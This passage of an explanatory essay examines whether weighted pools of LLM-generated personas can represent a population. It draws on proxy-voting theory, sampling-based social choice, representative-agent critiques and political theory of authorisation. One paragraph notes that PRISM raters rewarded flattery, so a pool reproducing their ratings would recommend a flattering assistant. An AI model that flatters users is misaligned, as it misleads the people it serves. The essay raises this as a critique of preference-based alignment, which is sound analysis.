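The whole workforce has a median of 5. Without proxies, the median of the three is 2. With proxies, the voter at 6 holds more than half the weight, so the median is 6. The mean also improves, from 3 to 4.25.

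Cohensius and colleagues proved that proxies never make the result worse when votes are aggregated by the median. Everyone above the population's median picks either the active voter closest to that median or someone higher, so at least half the weight lies at or above that voter. By the same argument, at least half lies at or below. The weighted median is therefore that voter's position, and no other active voter is closer to the population's median.

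Proxies make the error much smaller. The expected squared error falls roughly in proportion to 1/n without proxies, where n is the number of active voters, and in proportion to 1/n² with them. Cohensius and colleagues proved the faster rate for symmetric distributions of opinion and found it in simulations of others. If opinions are spread evenly from −1 to 1, a hundred active voters typically miss the median by about 0.1 without proxies and by less than 0.02 with them.

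The mean has no such guarantee for every group. If opinions are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the population's mean is 1/2. Active voters at 1/4, 1/4 and 1 also have a mean of 1/2, but proxy weights move it to 17/32. On average over many random groups, however, proxies improve the mean too.

Results are more mixed when people vote on many yes/no questions. Cohensius and colleagues gave each person a fixed chance of disagreeing with the majority on any question. With enough questions, nearly everyone whose chance is below one half picks the active voter who disagrees least often. That voter then has most of the weight and decides every question. The researchers call this a "dictatorship of the best expert", where "best" only means closest to majority opinion.

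Whether this helps depends on how many people turn up. If the chances of disagreeing are spread evenly between 0 and 66%, their formulas give the following error rates:

| Active voters | Simple majority vote | With proxies |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% of questions wrong | 11% |
| 51 | 0.6% | 1.3% |

Cohensius and colleagues also used real data: approval ballots from the 2002 French presidential election, rankings of types of sushi, and students' course choices. The dictatorship was much milder there, with weight going to several voters who often agreed with the majority. Proxies reduced the error in every dataset except with very small samples of French voters. This is nearly the reverse of the theory, in which small samples benefit most.

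They also considered people who vote only if doing so would improve the result for them. With the median rule and proxies, only the voter closest to the population's median still votes, and the outcome doesn't change. So on a single scale, one person can be enough to reach the whole population's decision, if everyone else's positions determine who that person is.

That proviso distinguishes proxy voting from the fitted pools. In the pension example, a voter's weight of 60% means that 60% of the employees are closer to that voter than to the other two, but a fitted weight doesn't have this meaning. Two different pairs of proxies can match the shares of Population 1 above. In one pair, neither proxy answers like anyone in the population. In the other, one proxy says yes to both questions and the other says no to both, so everyone has a proxy who agrees with them completely.

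Researchers with individual records could check this by finding each real respondent's nearest proxy and counting how often the two agree. Kumagae and Kaneko ran a similar test when they compared real and simulated sets of answers, and the language models did badly.

### How many proxies it takes to be close to everyone

In *Representative Proxy Voting*, Anshelevich, Fitzsimmons and colleagues (2020) asked how many proxies are needed to give every possible voter a suitable one. Their proxies are invented, like personas. The options lie on a line from 0 to 1, and the designer places the proxies knowing where the options are but not where the voters are. Each voter favours the nearest option and delegates to the nearest proxy, which votes for the option nearest to itself. A set of proxies is θ-representative if every voter's favourite option is within θ of the one their proxy votes for.

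Spacing the proxies evenly can fail. For example, suppose the options are at 0, 0.4 and 1, the proxies are at 0, 0.5 and 1, and θ is 0.3. A voter at 0.22 favours the option at 0.4 but is closest to the proxy at 0, who votes for the option at 0. These two options are 0.4 apart, more than the 0.3 allowed.

The solution is to group the options and put the boundaries between proxies in the gaps between groups. The first group contains the leftmost option and all the options within θ of it. The next option starts a new group in the same way, and so on. Putting proxies on the last option of one group and the first option of the next places a boundary midway between them. Each group starts more than θ to the right of the one before, which limits the number of boundaries. Two proxies per boundary are always enough, and if the proxies don't have to sit on options, some can serve two boundaries.

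| Largest allowed distance θ | Proxies placed on options: always enough | Proxies placed anywhere: always enough | Proxies placed anywhere: sometimes necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.10 | 18 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 38 | 30 | 20 |

These numbers don't depend on how many voters there are or what they think. The guarantee also covers the outcome if the voting rule always chooses an option that beats every other in a head-to-head vote, and ties always go the same way, left or right. The option the proxies choose is then within θ of the one direct voting would choose.

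All of this assumes that opinions lie on one line, and Anshelevich and colleagues leave more general arrangements as an open problem. This is a severe assumption for surveys. Suchecki and Florès estimated that people's answers to 15 attitude questions vary along nearly ten dimensions. If ten proxies cover a line, a grid with the same spacing needs a hundred to cover a square and a thousand to cover a cube.

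Matching a population's totals takes far fewer respondents than finding each person a proxy with similar views, because individual differences cancel out in an average but not when one person is matched to another. A small pool can therefore be accurate about the whole population even if many people in that population have no one in the pool who thinks like them.

Which people serve as representatives may also matter less than one would expect. Dhamal, Vallam and Narahari (2017), in *Modeling Spread of Preferences in Social Networks for Sampling-based Preference Aggregation*, collected rankings of five alternatives on each of eight topics from 844 Facebook users, along with the friendships between them. They looked for small groups whose combined ranking came close to that of all the users. Using the friendships to choose the group helped on personal topics such as lifestyle, but on social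 topics such as government policy, a random group of reasonable size did well enough. Users also disagreed less on the social topics, where two users typically ranked 30% of pairs of alternatives in opposite orders, compared with 40% on the personal topics.

### Deciding from a sample of people and questions

In practice, nobody asks every representative every question. In *Representative Social Choice*, Qiu (2024) studies decisions based on a random sample of pairs of one person and one issue. For each pair, the decision-maker sees the person's preference on that issue, and then has to choose one package of decisions covering all issues. Qiu gives jury trials, legislatures and AI alignment as examples. In alignment, the sample is the set of human ratings, and the possible packages are the ways a trained model could behave.

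For yes/no issues, Qiu scores a package by the average share of people who agree with it on each issue, giving more important issues more weight. A package may score well on the sample by luck, and this risk grows with the variety of packages on offer. Qiu measures this variety with the VC dimension, V, a standard quantity in machine learning theory. Here V is the largest number of issues on which the available packages include every combination of yes and no. V is 1 if the only packages are two party platforms that disagree on everything, and 100 if any combination is possible on 100 issues.

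With a probability of at least 1 − δ, every package's score on the sample is within ε of its score in the population if the number of pairs is at least

(c/ε²) · V · (log V + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))

where c is a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. The package with the best score on the sample is then within 2ε of the best possible score. Cutting the error in half takes a little over four times as many pairs. The size of the population doesn't appear at all, which supports the idea that a limited sample can speak for a very large group.

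The guarantee requires random draws of both people and issues, but developers usually get their ratings from screened crowdworkers. The guarantee also covers only the average. In both populations with the AI assistant, every package scores exactly 50%, so Qiu's measure gives the same score to an assistant that gives half the people nothing and one that gives everyone something.

When an issue has three or more options, even a sample that matches the population exactly may not yield a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair. Suppose a third of the population ranks three options A, B, C, another third ranks them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, so any ranking goes against a two-thirds majority on at least one pair.

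The economist Kenneth Arrow turned this kind of problem into a famous theorem about voting rules, and Qiu proves a version for samples. If every combination of rankings is available, no rule can meet all of these conditions with near certainty as the sample grows:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, the rule doesn't choose a package that reverses those two when the same package with them in the preferred order is available.
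- The order of two options in the result depends only on how people rank those two.
- Unless people are exactly evenly divided between two options, the rule settles on one order for them.

Arrow also required that no single person decide everything, but random sampling treats people as interchangeable and so rules that out automatically.

Constraints between decisions avoid Qiu's impossibility result only in some cases. In one of Qiu's examples, a jury ranks acquittal, community service and prison for three defendants. The jurors think it unfair to punish someone who stole $5,000 more harshly than someone who stole $50,000, which rules out some combinations of rankings for those two. The third defendant faces an unrelated fraud charge, and the jury may rank that person's outcomes in any order. Qiu proves that one such unconstrained issue is enough for the impossibility to hold. More generally,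 moving one option above another on an issue is safe if it always turns an available combination of rankings into another available one. The impossibility holds if the safe moves on some issue form a loop through at least three options, such as A above B, B above C and C above A. Without such loops, rules that meet the conditions exist for some sets of available combinations, though perhaps not for all.

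This is a weak objection to proxies in particular, because a vote by the entire population would have the same problem. But it does show that even with accurate shares, someone still has to choose a rule for turning preferences into a decision, and reasonable rules can produce different winners from the same preferences. P2P doesn't provide this rule, since it predicts only what share of people would pick each option.

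### One representative for many different people

Economists had a similar argument about models that replace all consumers with one "representative" individual, whose choices equal everyone's combined. Kirman (1992) argued in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* that this reduction is unjustified even if every person chooses rationally, and that its conclusions are usually misleading and often wrong.

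A representative can match a group's choices perfectly and still rank policies in the opposite order. Suppose 60 of 100 commuters take the bus, 40 take the train, and each would find switching as bad as losing £5 a day. A representative who doesn't care which she takes, and takes the bus on 60% of days, matches the group's choices. The city proposes to close the bus line and give everyone £1 a day from the savings. The representative gains £1 and loses nothing, so she is in favour. The 40 train passengers also gain £1 each, but the 60 bus passengers each lose £4 after counting the £1 they receive. Most commuters therefore oppose the plan, and their losses total £240 a day, against gains of £40 for the rest.

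The representative fails because she turns disagreement between people into indifference within one person. P2P's optional reference respondent is an artificial member of this kind. It helps predict shares, but if someone used a pool that relied on it to find out who would lose from a policy, a large part of the weight would belong to a member with no stake in that policy.

Jackson and Yariv show in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents* that a single individual can rarely have preferences of the same form as the people it represents. This is possible only if each person's utility is linear in what they receive, so that every extra pound is worth as much as the last, and any personal trait, such as risk aversion, is added as a separate term.

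Patience is one trait that causes problems. Suppose each year of waiting reduces the value of a payment by 10% for Ann and by 50% for Bob. Offered £100 now or £135 next year, Ann waits, because the later payment is worth £121.50 to her. Bob takes the £100, because the later payment is worth only £67.50 to him. Their valuations add up to £200 for the payment now and £189 for the payment next year, so a representative that maximised the total would take the money now. If the choice is instead between £100 in ten years and £135 in eleven, Ann still prefers the later payment and Bob the earlier one. But Bob puts almost no value on either, so Ann's valuations determine which total is larger, and the representative waits. The representative's choice therefore depends on how far away the payments are, even though Ann's and Bob's choices do not.

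A weighted pool can avoid both problems by keeping the people separate. With equal weights on proxies for Ann and Bob, it predicts that half of the population waits, whatever the dates. With a bus proxy and a train proxy, it predicts that 60% object to closing the bus line. This is an advantage over asking a model to answer as an average American. But the pool would need more than the share of people who give each answer to predict the £240 loss, because a person who barely prefers the bus gives the same answer as one who depends on it.

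### The right to act for other people

So far, representation has meant some form of resemblance. In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin argued that resemblance is only one part of the idea. People also say that someone represents them when they have authorised that person to act in their name, or when that person has to answer to them afterwards. A lawyer can represent a client without resembling the client. Pitkin's own account of political representation centres on acting in people's interests and being responsive to them.

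A fitted pool does poorly on all of these except resemblance. The population didn't appoint the personas and can't dismiss them, and the personas don't change when people change their minds. Wang and colleagues accept that a fitted pool can become outdated as attitudes shift, and suggest refitting it regularly to shorter or cheaper surveys. That would make the pool follow opinion more closely, but the researchers would decide when to refit it and which questions to ask.

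They would also decide which weights to use, and many sets of weights can fit the same results. If two sets fit equally well but one predicts 40% support for a policy and the other predicts 60%, choosing between them amounts to a political decision. An elected representative who made that decision would have to defend it to voters.

One reply is that a procedure can confer authority. The law authorises the method of drawing jurors, even though no defendant or voter picks them individually, and human panels chosen by lot rely on the same idea. A legislature could likewise adopt a method for building and weighting a pool, require its operators to publish the personas and weights, and let people challenge the results. The pool would still differ from a jury in an important way, because jurors hear evidence, argue with one another and can refuse to agree, while a persona in P2P only picks an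 option from a list.

Another reply is to let people choose their own proxies. In proxy voting, a voter authorises a proxy by handing over the vote, and keeps some control if they can take it back. Anshelevich and colleagues' results show that the proxies don't have to be human, since voters could delegate to invented positions. The researchers suggest that when the options are complicated policies, people may find a proxy easier to relate to than the options themselves. Simulated proxies could work in the same way if real people read the personas' answers and decided which one, if any, should speak for them. The weights would then come from people's choices instead of a regression, but running such a system would mean consulting the population, which proxies are supposed to make unnecessary.

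### Preferences as the wrong target

Some critics would object even to a perfectly authorised pool, because it reports preferences. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and Ashton argue that preferences don't capture the content of people's values and that some preferences are not acceptable guides to action. They propose that AI systems instead follow standards suited to their social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that the people affected negotiate and agree on those standards.

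A practical reason to take this seriously is that the returning PRISM participants rewarded flattery. A pool that reproduced their ratings exactly would recommend flattery too. A standard for assistants, like the one for doctors, could forbid it even though people enjoy it in the moment.

Surveys are still useful after a move to standards, because someone has to find out which standards people would accept. A pollster can ask people whether an assistant should ever flatter its users as easily as whether they liked a particular reply, and a proxy pool could predict their answers to both kinds of question equally well. But a pool fitted to people's earlier answers estimates the views they held before negotiating. It can't replace the negotiation itself, in which people hear reasons they hadn't considered, give up one demand in return for another, and sometimes change their minds.

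Wang and colleagues mention that a weighted pool could later be used to draft resolutions and offer suggestions, and note that nobody has yet worked out how to combine many personas' written answers into a representative one. Drafting resolutions would be closer to acting for people than predicting percentages is, so objections about authority and negotiation would apply more strongly.

### Proxies as estimates

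Most of these objections are much weaker if the pool's output is an estimate rather than a vote. An opinion poll informs someone whose authority comes from elsewhere, and that person can ignore it or order another one. Nobody authorises the poll's respondents to govern, and pollsters don't claim otherwise.

Treating the output as an estimate also means reporting its error. A pool with P2P's typical error of 12 points might predict 55% support for a policy. If its errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, there is about one chance in three that true support is below half. That 55% would be a clear win in a vote, but as an estimate it is too close to call, and somebody should ask real people. A council with a hundred draft questions could use a pool this way to decide which most need a proper survey.

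P2P can also be defended as a benchmark for methods that need private data or expensive training. This use doesn't require a theory of representation. It works even if P2P represents the population poorly, as long as researchers test P2P and the other method on the same questions.

The most attractive argument for proxies is that they could include people whom nobody consults. Cohensius and colleagues observe that a few dedicated people often decide online votes because most others don't bother to take part, so the outcome may be quite unrepresentative. Developers similarly make many small choices about a model's behaviour without asking anyone outside the company. A rough estimate of public opinion may be better than the developers' own guess, especially if the alternative is no consultation. Wang and colleagues add that the method needs no specialised computing hardware, so small institutions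 and independent researchers can use it.

This method is hardest to apply to people whom pollsters neglect, because the weights must be fitted to real answers from the population, and a group that no survey covers has none. Even when P2P had a survey to fit, its predictions for Hong Kong leaned towards American opinion. The pool is therefore least reliable for the people who are consulted least, and a developer who sees plausible numbers might decide that asking them is unnecessary.

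Wang and colleagues themselves warn that the language models behind the personas may pass on social biases, stereotypes and culturally skewed answers, and that some generated profiles may contain sensitive or opinionated material. They describe the weighted pool as an "auxiliary tool" for understanding patterns in human choices and say it should not replace people in critical policy-making.
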